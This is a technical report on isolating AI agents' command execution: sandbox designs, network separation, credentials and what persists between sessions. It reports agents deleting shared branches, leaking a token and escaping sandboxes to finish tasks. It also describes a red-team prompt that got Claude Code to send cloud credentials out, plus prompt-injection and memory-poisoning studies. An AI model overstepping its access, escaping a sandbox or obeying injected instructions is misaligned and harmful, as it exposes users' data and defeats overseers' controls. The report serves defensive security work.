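# Ephemeral, network-separated execution environments for AI agents, and how many agents run in them

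## Where an AI agent's commands run, and why it matters

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions, which other software carries out. These actions are often commands that a programmer might type into a terminal, such as listing files, installing a package or running tests. The commands run on a real or virtual computer, called the agent's execution environment. This may be a developer's own laptop, with years of files and saved passwords, or a virtual machine created a minute ago that holds a copy of one project. The same agent behavior can do very different amounts of damage in these two environments.

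Agents that write software are already common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up in which 59% did in April 2026. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites an estimate that spending on AI coding applications reached an annualised $34 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025.

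### One task through the loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a program that prints the wrong date on invoices. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles this kind of request. Other agents work in much the same way.

The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note about the folder the agent is working in, and the developer's request, then sends it to the model. The reply is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. Here the first reply would probably be a request to run a command that lists the project's files. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The same loop repeats for requests to read the file that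 handles dates, run the tests (one fails), change a line, and run the tests again (they pass). The model then writes a message reporting that the invoices now carry the right date, and control returns to the developer.

A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin notes, so one typed sentence may set off hundreds of commands. The agent's closing message is a poor guide to what those commands did. The main product is the changed files, but even they don't show every effect. A command can delete data elsewhere on the machine, or a file read can expose a password, with no sign of either in the finished code.

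An AI agent's model only produces text. Its commands, such as a request to run tests, have no effect until a program called the harness passes them to a computer that runs them. People write the harness and choose the computer. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a paper on how harnesses affect the quality of coding agents, defines the harness as the layer that mediates between the model and the execution environment.

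### Two machines

An AI agent's commands usually run on a different computer from the model. The computer that runs the commands is the execution environment. Codex's command-line version, for example, sends requests to the model over a network but runs commands on the developer's own machine. The developer can switch it to another model provider without changing where the commands run. Security at the data centre that hosts the model can help prevent theft of the model, for instance, but it doesn't protect the files on the developer's machine.

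The harness can run inside or outside the agent's workspace. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an April 2026 engineering post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes both arrangements. Anthropic first put the harness, the session log and the workspace in one container, a walled-off group of processes, so the code that Claude wrote ran alongside the session's credentials. Anthropic then moved the harness out. The harness now calls the workspace like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back, and it can start a new workspace if the old one fails. Engineers call such a workspace a sandbox when it limits what the code inside can reach.

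Moving the harness out of the isolated environment weakens security only slightly, as long as the agent's commands still run inside it. Anthropic also moved the harness out of the virtual machine in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, because faults in the virtual machine had been crashing the whole agent. It judged the security impact minimal because the virtual machine still restricted file and network access for the code that the agent ran.

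One agent can have several execution environments at once, which complicates any attempt to count isolated agents. The sandbox in Codex covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides. Tools that the user connects from other suppliers run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. An agent may therefore run its commands in a well-sealed sandbox and still act on the world through a calendar or database tool outside it.

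### What a command meets when it runs

The rest of this report uses a few ordinary computing terms, and the command that runs the invoice tests illustrates most of them.

When the harness passes that command on, the operating system starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory. A process normally has the permissions of the user account that started it, so on a developer's laptop the test command can read nearly everything the developer can, most of it unrelated to invoices.

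The process can use the disk or the network card only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and checks each request against rules about which account may open which file. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) apply this design to agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They treat the AI model as an untrusted user and the software that runs the agent as the kernel, which controls that user's access to everything of value. The four general-purpose assistants they examined, which run on people's own machines, did badly by this standard. In all four, the check on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that handled incoming text. An operating system designed that way would let any compromised program tamper with the rules meant to restrain it.

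A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer. It has its own kernel, files and processes, and it runs on a physical host under a program, the hypervisor, that shares out the host's hardware. A command that wrecks the files in a virtual machine leaves the host's files alone, unless somebody has connected the two. (Containers, which share the host's kernel, and microVMs, which are small and quick to start, are the other common ways to divide a machine.)

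A credential, such as a password, key file, or token, proves to a service who is making a request. A token is a string of characters that a service issues and later accepts as proof. Services often cannot tell the owner of a credential from anyone else who presents it. A process that finds a credential on the disk can therefore use it to act on services outside the environment, which makes credentials the most consequential thing an environment can contain.

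A proxy receives network requests from the environment and either refuses them or forwards them, sometimes with changes. In Anthropic's hosted service, a proxy lets agents use credentials without holding them. When an agent requests a call to an outside service, the proxy fetches the token from a store outside the sandbox and makes the call.

Finally, prompt injection is specific to language models. An attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, a file or the output of a tool, and the model follows them as though the user had given them. This can happen because the loop puts everything the agent reads into the same prompt as the user's request. Pirch and colleagues found that all four assistants mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way. If the invoice project includes a file of notes that a stranger wrote, the stranger's text enters the prompt when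 the agent reads the file.

### Three sources of harm and one kind of limit

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, groups the security risks of agents by source. The first is user misuse, which includes both malicious use and users having the agent run destructive commands they don't understand. The second is model misbehaviour, in which the agent takes a harmful action that nobody requested. The third is external attackers, who work through the content and tools the agent uses or directly attack the software around it.

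Most recorded cases of model misbehaviour are mundane. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some from the company's internal log: an agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they are also better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task they had been given.

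Anthropic distinguishes how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do. The blast radius is the most harm an agent could do with the access it has. If *p* is the probability of a serious failure during a task and *B* is the blast radius, the expected loss from that failure is at most *p* × *B*. Training and safeguards lower *p*, while each new permission raises *B*. Nobody knows *p* very well, because it depends on attackers who adapt and on models that change every few months. *B* is easier to estimate. Engineers can in principle work it out from a list of what the environment holds and what it can reach, though the list is easy to get wrong.

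A limit on *B* applies regardless of why the agent acted. If a credential never enters the sandbox, a careless user cannot have the agent leak it, an overeager model cannot find it while trying to work around an error, and an attacker's hidden instructions cannot extract it. Likewise, none of them can make use of a network connection that the environment does not have. Mehta and Agarwal (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, reach the same position after a year of running an agent with access to production systems at Microsoft. They assume that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, and they treat any control it can inspect or influence as one it may bypass.

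In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher on the company's internal attack team persuaded an employee to start Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a prompt that looked like routine set-up work but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The model's safeguards were designed to detect departures from what the user wanted, but this instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the attack, either by keeping the credentials file out of reach or by blocking the transfer with a control on egress (traffic leaving the environment). Because this was a single prompt built to succeed, the result doesn't indicate how often such attacks work in general, but it does show that a safeguard based on the user's intentions can fail almost completely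 when the user has been fooled.

The limit applies to good and bad actions alike, whatever their cause. It allows any harm that stays inside it, so an agent in a perfectly sealed environment can still ruin the project it is working on. It also blocks useful work that would reach outside it. Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes in its chat product in short-lived containers on its own servers. It describes the blast radius there as minimal, but Claude can also do very little there, since it has no lasting workspace and cannot touch the user's files.

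### Why not simply ask the user?

An alternative to restricting an agent's access is to have a person approve each action. Claude Code originally worked this way, asking permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts.

That figure alone doesn't show that users are inattentive, because most commands in a coding session are harmless and a perfectly attentive user would also approve most of them. A later experiment tested how often people refuse dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt, partway through, showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about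 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts. By then the share of prompts that users approved in ordinary use had reached 97%.

The testers were not working on their own code, and people may take more care when their own files are at stake. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. But the survey by Wu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Of 203 developers, 64% said that they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote for them, the figure was 61%. The action they most often approved this way was access to the internet and other outside services (36%), which is how data gets out. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who were not (70% against 43%).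 The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample does not represent developers at large, but people have little obvious reason to exaggerate how often they skip close review.

A second AI model can approve commands instead of a person, without fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had faced. This is far better than the 13.6% under human approval, but some dangerous commands still get through. If the classifier had an independent 89% chance of stopping each dangerous command, it would stop ten out of ten only about 31% of the time. On a small set of 52 real overeager actions, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17%.

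Mehta and Agarwal reserve human approval for irreversible actions with grave consequences, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Approval works best when requests for it are rare, and limiting the agent's environment is one way to reduce them. Permission prompts in Claude Code fell by 84% after Anthropic added a sandbox that confined changes to the project folder and blocked the network by default.

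How much protection such limits give depends on what they are. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing the state that agents leave behind, describes a common arrangement in which the harness creates a container for a task, runs the agent's commands inside it and removes it when the task ends. This makes the environment short-lived but does not determine what the container can contact while it exists, and removing the container does not undo changes the agent made to outside services. The first question is therefore what makes an environment ephemeral and network-separated. Ephemeral means that nothing carries over from one piece of work to the next except through a declared and checked output. Network-separated means that the environment can reach other systems, directly or through an intermediary, only over approved and enforced connections. The second question is what share of agents run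 in environments with both properties. Answering it requires first deciding what to count, even with published internal figures such as those in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

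## Separating the agent from the host machine

An execution environment usually runs on a host computer, which may be the developer's laptop or a server running thousands of environments. Deleting the environment and restricting its network access are reliable protections only if the agent's code stays out of the host. Code that takes over the host remains after the environment is deleted, and it can often switch off network rules that the host enforces.

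Engineers mostly use four designs to separate an agent from its host machine: operating-system rules on an ordinary process, containers, a kernel that runs as an ordinary program, and microVMs. Suppose the command that runs the invoice tests also tries to open a file in the developer's home folder that holds a cloud access key, perhaps because an attacker planted code in a package the project uses. Opening the file takes a system call, a request to a kernel. The designs differ in which kernel receives that request and which files that kernel can access.

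### Rules on an ordinary process

The lightest design runs the agent's command as an ordinary process on the host, under rules that the host's kernel enforces. Landlock is a rule system inside the Linux kernel, and Seatbelt is its rough equivalent on macOS. Bubblewrap is a small Linux tool that starts a process with a private view of the file system.

Under Landlock, the host's kernel checks the request for the key file against the rules attached to the process, finds that the home folder is not among the permitted paths, and returns an error. Under bubblewrap, the kernel looks for the path in the private view, which contains only the folders that the launcher put there, and reports that no such file exists. Either way, only the host's kernel and its rules protect the key. The host is exposed if the kernel has a flaw that the process can trigger, or if the rules permit too much.

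In return, the design adds almost no overhead. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that combines Landlock with seccomp, a Linux filter on system calls. On a six-core workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command. A database ran as fast inside it as outside, and Sandlock needs no memory for a second kernel because it doesn't run one. Python, Node and common build and test tools ran unmodified once the testers had given them access to their temporary folders. The main compatibility limit is that the host must run Linux 6.12 or later.

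Wang and Zheng treat the host's kernel as trusted and leave flaws in it out of scope. They recommend a microVM instead for running hostile code from several customers on one machine. How a well-written rule set compares with the heavier designs on a single developer's machine is less clear. In *SideKernel*, a paper on a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, Prasakis (2026) takes it as established that containers isolate less well than microVMs. He leaves the question open for Seatbelt, since the answer depends on which attacks are considered.

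### Containers

A container combines several features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of files, other processes and network connections. Control groups cap the memory and processor time the group can use, and seccomp restricts which system calls it can make. Docker is the best-known tool for building and starting containers.

The host's kernel again handles the request for the key file, but this time it looks for the path in the container's own file tree, which Docker assembled from an image (a packaged set of files). The developer's home folder isn't in the image, so the kernel reports that the file doesn't exist. If the developer mounted the home folder in the container, however, the kernel opens the key file. As with Landlock, a single exploitable flaw in the host's kernel is enough to expose the host.

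Blocking more system calls would give an attacker less to work with, but each blocked call may also break a legitimate program. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) notes that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu needs 224. Choosing which calls to block is harder for coding agents, because they install and run whatever software a project needs.

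Recent measurements only partly support containers' reputation for starting quickly. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) reports start-up times of 568 milliseconds on a cloud server with a solid-state disk and 1,157 milliseconds on one with a hard disk. Creating the namespaces, which provide much of the isolation, took only 8 to 10 milliseconds, and most of the rest was Docker's own overhead. Wang and Zheng find that Docker starts about 44 times more slowly than Sandlock, but the gap is a poor measure of how much time isolation adds. Bubblewrap also uses namespaces, and they report that it starts in roughly 30 milliseconds.

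On a Mac, Docker Desktop runs its containers inside a Linux virtual machine, which made start-up 2.69 times slower than on native Linux in the same measurements. The containers share the virtual machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not by itself expose macOS.

### A kernel in user space

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the agent's code and the host's. This kernel, the Sentry, is a reimplementation of much of Linux in the programming language Go, and it runs as an ordinary program with few permissions. A companion process, the Gofer, handles access to files outside the sandbox.

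When the test command tries to open the key file, gVisor intercepts the system call and passes it to the Sentry. The Sentry handles requests for files it maintains itself, such as a list of running processes, without involving the host. For an ordinary file, it sends a request to the Gofer, which can access only the folders that the sandbox's configuration grants. The key file isn't in those folders, so the command gets an error. If the file is permitted, as the invoice code is, the Gofer opens it and passes back a handle that the Sentry can read from and write to. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry never forwards a system call to the host unchanged, and it cannot open host files itself unless the directfs setting is on.

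An attacker who wants to reach the host must exploit a flaw in the Sentry, gVisor's own kernel, and then another in the host's kernel, using only the few system calls the Sentry is allowed to make. The two kernels share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to appear in both. gVisor's developers say this design doesn't protect against attacks that read secrets through processor timing, mistakes in the software that launches the sandbox, or access to anything the configuration lets the code reach.

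Sources disagree about whether gVisor is weaker than a virtual machine. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) ranks it below Kata Containers, a virtual-machine design, because the host's kernel still handles some calls. gVisor's developers argue that a virtual machine also causes calls on the host, and that the code that imitates hardware devices can be more complex than a simple system call. Both points are fair, and the comparison depends on how much host code an attacker can reach, which varies with the configuration as well as the design.

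Interception slows every system call. When the company Ant ran gVisor in production, the overhead was about 800 nanoseconds per call, compared with about 70 nanoseconds for a native call (gVisor, 2021). Pure computation runs at full speed, so the effect on a program depends on how often it calls the kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in a healthcare company, reports 20 to 40% slower sequential file reads and an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection. Neither mattered much there, because each call to the AI model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. The Sentry also uses a small and mostly fixed amount of memory per sandbox, according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*.

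Compatibility is the more serious drawback, since a program fails if it needs a Linux feature that nobody has reimplemented. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 coding tasks both in gVisor and in ordinary containers. Tests passed in 86.78% of runs in ordinary containers, compared with 85.18% in gVisor at first and 86.91% after the engineers fixed the problems they found. The initial gap was larger on one set of 7,046 tasks, where 20.5% passed in gVisor and 27.7% in ordinary containers. In another case, a small difference in how gVisor handled one system call made a terminal program use almost a whole processor core while idle. The results come from a satisfied adopter and were published on gVisor's own site, but the side-by-side design is sound. Without it, the 13% of tasks that failed in ordinary containers could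 easily have been blamed on gVisor.

### MicroVMs

A microVM is a small virtual machine that runs the agent's code on its own complete Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services and released in 2018, runs on the host, where it creates microVMs and emulates their few devices.

The guest kernel receives the request for the key file and searches its own virtual disk, which holds the project and some tools but nothing from the developer's home folder. It reports that the file doesn't exist. When the command opens the invoice code, the guest kernel finds which blocks of the virtual disk contain it and requests them from the virtual disk device. Firecracker reads the blocks from a disk-image file through the host's kernel and returns them. The host's kernel never receives the name of the file the agent wanted. Agache and colleagues chose to pass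 blocks rather than share host folders because file-system code is large and complex, and passing blocks keeps the guest away from much of the host's file-system code.

The design assumes that an attacker may control everything inside the microVM, including the guest kernel. To reach the host, the attacker needs a flaw in the devices Firecracker emulates or in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. If the flaw is in Firecracker, the attacker gains control only of a process that a wrapper, the jailer, has restricted to 24 system calls and almost no files, and must still get past those restrictions. A flaw in KVM could expose the host directly. Firecracker has less code to attack than QEMU, the general-purpose program it replaced, with about 50,000 lines compared with more than 1.4 million.

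In the 2020 tests, a Firecracker microVM started running application code in under 125 milliseconds, and one host could create up to 150 microVMs per second. That startup time relied on a stripped-down guest kernel, and the kernel that shipped with Ubuntu added 900 milliseconds. The host program that runs each microVM had a memory overhead of about 3 megabytes, compared with about 131 for QEMU. The guest kernel also uses part of the microVM's own memory.

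Agache and colleagues found no software that failed to run in a microVM, apart from software with special hardware needs. Those exceptions can matter for AI work because Firecracker offered no graphics processors, and it also could not run Windows. By contrast, Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran AI models on graphics processors inside gVisor. Tan and colleagues had another reason to avoid microVMs, which need direct access to a physical server's virtualisation hardware, whereas gVisor runs inside the ordinary virtual machines that cloud companies rent out more cheaply.

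Kata Containers starts each container, or group of related containers, in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel, while keeping the usual container tools. A container's file requests therefore go to the guest kernel first, and an attacker has to get through the virtual-machine layer to reach the host. Kata can run on Firecracker or QEMU, and the choice greatly affects its memory use, because Firecracker's overhead is 3 megabytes and QEMU's is 131.

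All of these designs have an exception for mounted folders. If the developer shares a host folder with the environment so that the agent can work on it, the agent can change or delete its files, however strong the boundary is. Prasakis therefore limits SideKernel's protection of the host's files to those the user has not mounted.

### When start-up time matters

The start-up figures come from different machines and years, so small differences between them mean little. Large differences matter mainly when a harness creates a new sandbox for every command. Starting a container for each of 60 commands, at 568 milliseconds per container, would take about 34 seconds in total, compared with about a third of a second with Sandlock. If the harness creates one environment for the whole task, the delay occurs once and is shorter than many individual model calls.

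Operators can also hide the start-up delay by starting environments in advance. The number they need to keep ready is the rate of new requests multiplied by the time each environment takes to start. With 8 requests per second and a start-up time of 0.125 seconds, that is 8 × 0.125 = 1 spare microVM.

Fetching the software for an environment often takes longer than creating the environment itself. *Readie* (2026), based on 6,833 agent sessions, finds that fetching images and packages makes agent sandboxes slow to start. Preparing everything beforehand is difficult because an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so it keeps requesting packages that nobody predicted. Saved copies of earlier sessions often don't fit later ones, and a single huge image containing every package also starts slowly.

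Choosing a design involves less of a trade-off between speed and safety than it used to. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system for running agents that gives each job its own Firecracker microVM, on the grounds that this is the strongest isolation option that still starts fast enough.

### Two boundaries

All of this concerns the boundary between the agent and the host, which Prasakis calls the south boundary. It protects the host from malware and from the deletion or alteration of its files. His north boundary separates the environment from every other machine, including those on the internet. It protects the data inside the environment from theft, and outsiders from attacks by the agent.

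A perfect south boundary does not secure the north one. Suppose the invoice project runs in a flawless microVM with an ordinary internet connection. The microVM holds a copy of the project, including some customers' addresses, and a token for the company's code repository. The agent reads a file in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the addresses and the token to a website. The agent sends them in a normal web request, which the guest kernel passes to the virtual network device and Firecracker forwards. Every component has worked as designed, and the agent did not have to escape the microVM because the addresses and the token were already inside it.

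The south boundary, between the environment and the host, keeps the agent from damaging the host's contents. The agent can still damage anything people put into the environment and anything the environment can contact. For example, it could use a repository token to delete branches, or use a network connection to attack a stranger's server. A product's choice of microVMs over containers is therefore no evidence of how well it protects against data theft.

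The programs that filter an environment's network traffic often run on its host, so an agent that breaks through the south boundary may be able to disable them and open the north boundary as well. But a microVM can make the north boundary easier to build. For example, *Tracekit Box* uses a Firecracker feature that lets the host give the microVM a few chosen channels and no general network connection.

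### Airlock: moving the gatekeeper off the host

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., November 2026) considers harnesses that use a supervisor, a program that checks the agent's file and network requests, holds its credentials and keeps a log. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox and takes over the machine where the supervisor runs can ignore the rules and rewrite the log. The paper treats this as a practical concern, citing cases in which agents escaped from both containers and virtual machines through configuration mistakes and software bugs.

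Airlock puts the agent in one virtual machine and the supervisor in another. Both are confidential virtual machines, so the processor and its firmware prevent the host's operating system from reading or changing their memory. Ordinary virtual machines lack this protection, so whoever controls the host controls them. The prototype implements the confidential virtual machines with Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture.

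The agent's machine has no usable disk or network card. When the test command tries to open the key file, the guest kernel writes the request into a small area of memory that only the two virtual machines can access. The supervisor's machine checks the request against the user's file policy. If the policy allows the read, the supervisor's machine reads the file from its own disk and writes the contents back into the shared memory. Otherwise, it refuses the request. Network requests take a similar path. The agent holds only fake credentials, and the supervisor substitutes the real ones in requests to approved destinations.

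An agent that takes complete control of its own virtual machine, including the kernel, still has to send every request to the supervisor. A hostile host operating system cannot read or alter the traffic between the agent's machine and the supervisor's. To get past the policy, an attacker must compromise the supervisor's machine, the firmware or the processor. Even if the supervisor's machine is compromised, older log entries survive because Airlock copies them to an external append-only ledger.

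Abdollahi and colleagues timed 12 agent tasks, six times each. Airlock raised the average time by 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Local work took 33% longer, but the total rose less because calls to the AI model took up most of each task. The outside ledger brought the average to 95.0 seconds, about 11% above the baseline, mainly because every new encrypted web connection had to wait about a quarter of a second for its log entry. Some operations slowed more: data passed between the two machines at 51 to 70% below the baseline rate, and small writes that had to reach the disk immediately took 2.5 times as long.

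These figures are provisional. No processor with Arm's feature was on sale when the team did the work, so they imitated it in software on a cheap development board. They expect real hardware to be faster. The baseline ran the same agent and supervisor together in a single confidential virtual machine, so the 7% covers only the overhead of separating them. Moving to confidential virtual machines in the first place adds further overhead. The team also didn't check whether the agents' answers were correct.

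Airlock still requires trust in the processor, the firmware (including the team's additions to it), and all the software in the supervisor's machine, including its kernel. It does not cover physical or denial-of-service attacks, and an agent that colludes with the host might still leak information through timing. Most importantly, its protection depends on the user choosing the right policy. Airlock makes the rules at the north boundary much harder to remove, but it does not prevent misuse of a service that those rules allow. If the policy lets the agent post to a website, the agent can send stolen customer addresses there.

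### The designs side by side

The suitable uses in this table are judgements from the evidence above. They concern only the south boundary, except in Airlock's case.

| Design | What the agent's code shares with the host | Cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on a process (Landlock, Seatbelt, bubblewrap) | The host's kernel, and any files the rules permit | About 5 ms per command for Sandlock (2026); no second kernel in memory; tools need access to their temporary folders | Many short commands on a developer's own machine |
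| Containers (Docker) | The host's kernel, and any mounted folders | 568 ms to start on a solid-state disk, 1,157 ms on a hard disk (2026); stricter call filters break more programs | Code that its owner largely trusts |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A restricted set of host system calls, and any mounted folders | Roughly 200 ms to start, by Wang and Zheng's estimate (2026); small fixed memory overhead; slower file access; occasional incompatibility | Untrusted code in large volumes, especially on rented virtual machines |
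| MicroVMs (Firecracker, Kata Containers) | KVM, the program that imitates the devices, and any mounted folders | For Firecracker, under 125 ms to start and about 3 MB of overhead (2020); no Windows or graphics processors | Hostile code, or many customers on one server |
| Paired confidential virtual machines (Airlock) | The processor and its firmware; the host still allocates memory and processor time | Tasks 7% longer, or 11% with the outside ledger, on imitated hardware (2026) | Agents with valuable credentials, or hosts that the owner doesn't trust, once the hardware is available |

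## What it means for an environment to be short-lived

An ephemeral environment must exist for one bounded piece of work and end with it, and it must pass on nothing except a declared and checked output. Neither condition sets a time limit, so a virtual machine that runs for days can be ephemeral. A container that exists for forty seconds but writes to a permanent folder is not ephemeral, because the next container can find what it wrote.

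Security standards limit both how long an environment lasts and how it can affect later work. NIST, the US standards institute, lists "non-persistence" in its catalogue of security controls, under which components should start in a known state and end either when a session closes or at regular intervals. Each organisation chooses the interval, so a server rebuilt once a month could qualify. SLSA's *Producing artifacts*, part of a standard for building software securely, instead requires that one build be unable to persist in or influence the next build's environment. That test suits agents better, since a monthly rebuild lets one task affect hundreds of others before the next rebuild. NIST still gives the main argument for destroying environments routinely, which is that doing so works even when nobody knows whether an attacker got in, and this is often hard to find out.

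### From clean image to revoked credentials

Suppose the agent fixes the invoice program in an ephemeral environment, which the operator creates from an image of the new machine's files. NIST advises taking images from trusted sources, such as read-only media, because any problem in the image carries over to the new machine. SLSA's *Build Env track basics* assumes full trust in the software that comes with the image, and warns that malicious software with high privileges might get around the other protections. If an earlier agent could alter the image, destroying that agent's machine would not remove its changes from later machines.

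Once the machine has started, the operator issues its credentials. The invoice agent needs a token for one code repository, and the token should expire soon after the task is due to end. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a security design for agents on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many servers. The design uses short-lived tokens that only the intended service accepts, and keeps Kubernetes access tokens out of the sandboxes that run generated code. The paper reports no measurements of how well the design works.

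The agent then does its work, and the harness exports the results before the machine disappears. *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when someone has planted a risk in their task, using a fresh container for each of 6,560 runs. At the end of each run, the researchers exported the finished work, a trace of the agent's actions, a list of what had changed, and records from the services the agent had used. An operator who exports only the finished work has little to examine if a problem emerges later.

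Checking the output is harder than confirming that the work is complete. In 66% of Zhou and colleagues' runs, the agent delivered what the user had asked for but also did something unsafe. Every run contained a planted risk, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. It does show that a missing or broken deliverable is an unreliable sign of unsafe behavior.

Destroying the environment removes its disk, its memory and every running process. The operator then revokes the credentials. A crash can prevent revocation, so giving the credentials a short expiry time is a useful backup.

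### What can outlive the machine

Mounted folders are the most obvious things that remain after an environment ends. Claude Cowork, for example, mounts a folder chosen by the user and a settings folder in its virtual machine. Anthropic offers three modes for mounted folders: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. Only the read-only mode stops the agent from leaving something in the folder. Blocking deletion stops the agent from removing the user's files, but the agent can still add a harmful one.

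Caches, which store the results of earlier work so that later tasks needn't repeat it, are less visible. Nx's *Build Cache Poisoning via Untrusted Pull Requests* describes a design in which builds of trusted code shared a cache with builds started by outside contributors. The design relied on two builds from the same source files producing the same result, so whichever finished first supplied the result for both. An untrusted build could therefore put malicious code into a trusted one, even if the operator destroyed both build machines afterwards. SLSA addresses this problem with a separate rule that a build must produce identical output whether or not it uses the cache.

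A snapshot is a saved copy of an environment. E2B, which provides cloud sandboxes, offers snapshots that capture memory and running processes as well as files. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these snapshots last until someone deletes them and that each can start many new sandboxes. If an attacker's program was running when the operator took the snapshot, it will be running in every sandbox started from it.

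Restoring a snapshot can cause trouble even if it contains nothing malicious, because the outside world isn't restored with it. An agent restored to a moment before it made a payment may pay again. Partial restores can cause similar trouble. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that a sandbox's files and its process memory depend on each other, so restoring only one makes them inconsistent. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that removes malware from a project, scans it and records a clean result. If the operator then restores the old files but keeps the agent's newer notes, the malware returns while the clean result stays in the notes.

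Agent memory can survive even when every machine is new. Many agents keep text files of preferences and project notes, which the harness loads into the prompt at the start of each session. An instruction planted in one of these files returns every time. Researchers disagree about how easily outsiders can plant one:

- Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tested Claude Code and Codex with four models. They found it difficult to make the agents overwrite their own memory files by showing them hostile content, but instructions already in the files could affect both current and later sessions.
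- Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, used documents, web pages and code repositories to make assistants store false memories about their users. This succeeded in up to 99.8% of attempts on GPT-5.5.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of memory. Gadgil and colleagues studied files of instructions that agents seem to treat as privileged, while many assistants are supposed to pick up facts about the user as they go. The 99.8% is also the highest reported rate for storing a false memory, which does harm only if the assistant later retrieves it and acts on it. *Zombie Agents* (2026) finds that the usual ways of trimming memory, such as cutting old entries or summarising them, do not reliably remove malicious instructions once they are stored.

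Deleting a container deletes its copy of a token, but the service that issued the token still accepts it, so an attacker who has another copy can still use it. In Claude Cowork, the user's main credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which receives a token with narrower permissions for that session. The operator can revoke this token without affecting the user's own access. Anything the agent wrote to a shared service, such as a package store, also remains after the machine is gone.

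Only the exported output is supposed to survive, so an attacker with no other route will try this one. The invoice agent's output might include the corrected date file and a small change to the test script. If the developer runs that script on a laptop the next morning, any malicious code in it runs with the developer's permissions. A check of only the file the developer asked about would miss that code.

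### Per command, task, session or user

Operators choose how much work each environment handles, and the shortest-lived option does not always leave the least behind. Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to individual shell commands. The sandboxed process ends with the command, but the project folder and any changes to it remain for the next command, so this is not an ephemeral environment. According to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, the sandbox also does not cover the agent's built-in tools or any tool servers the user has connected.

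*TenonAgent* (2026) describes a more thorough version, in which the system can discard the whole sandbox between actions and rebuild it later. Each action runs as a new process. Files that later actions need must be in named folders, and the system rebuilds everything else from a base image. This makes the surviving state easy to list, but listing it does not check its contents. Discarding the sandbox also doesn't work for some ordinary tasks, such as starting a server that later commands depend on, so *TenonAgent* keeps the sandbox running in that case.

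With one environment per task, the invoice agent can start a server and run the tests against it, and everything persists between commands. The next task gets a new environment. Zhou and colleagues' containers followed this pattern, with a new one for every run, but they had access to the public internet, so they were not network-separated.

The chat product claude.ai creates a new file system for each session. A session can include several requests, and a file left by one is still there for the next. The environment is therefore ephemeral if the unit of work is the session but not if it is the request, so a description of an environment as ephemeral should state the unit. Podala Narasimha also recommends one sandbox per session, and warns that a sandbox reused for different users can carry contamination between them.

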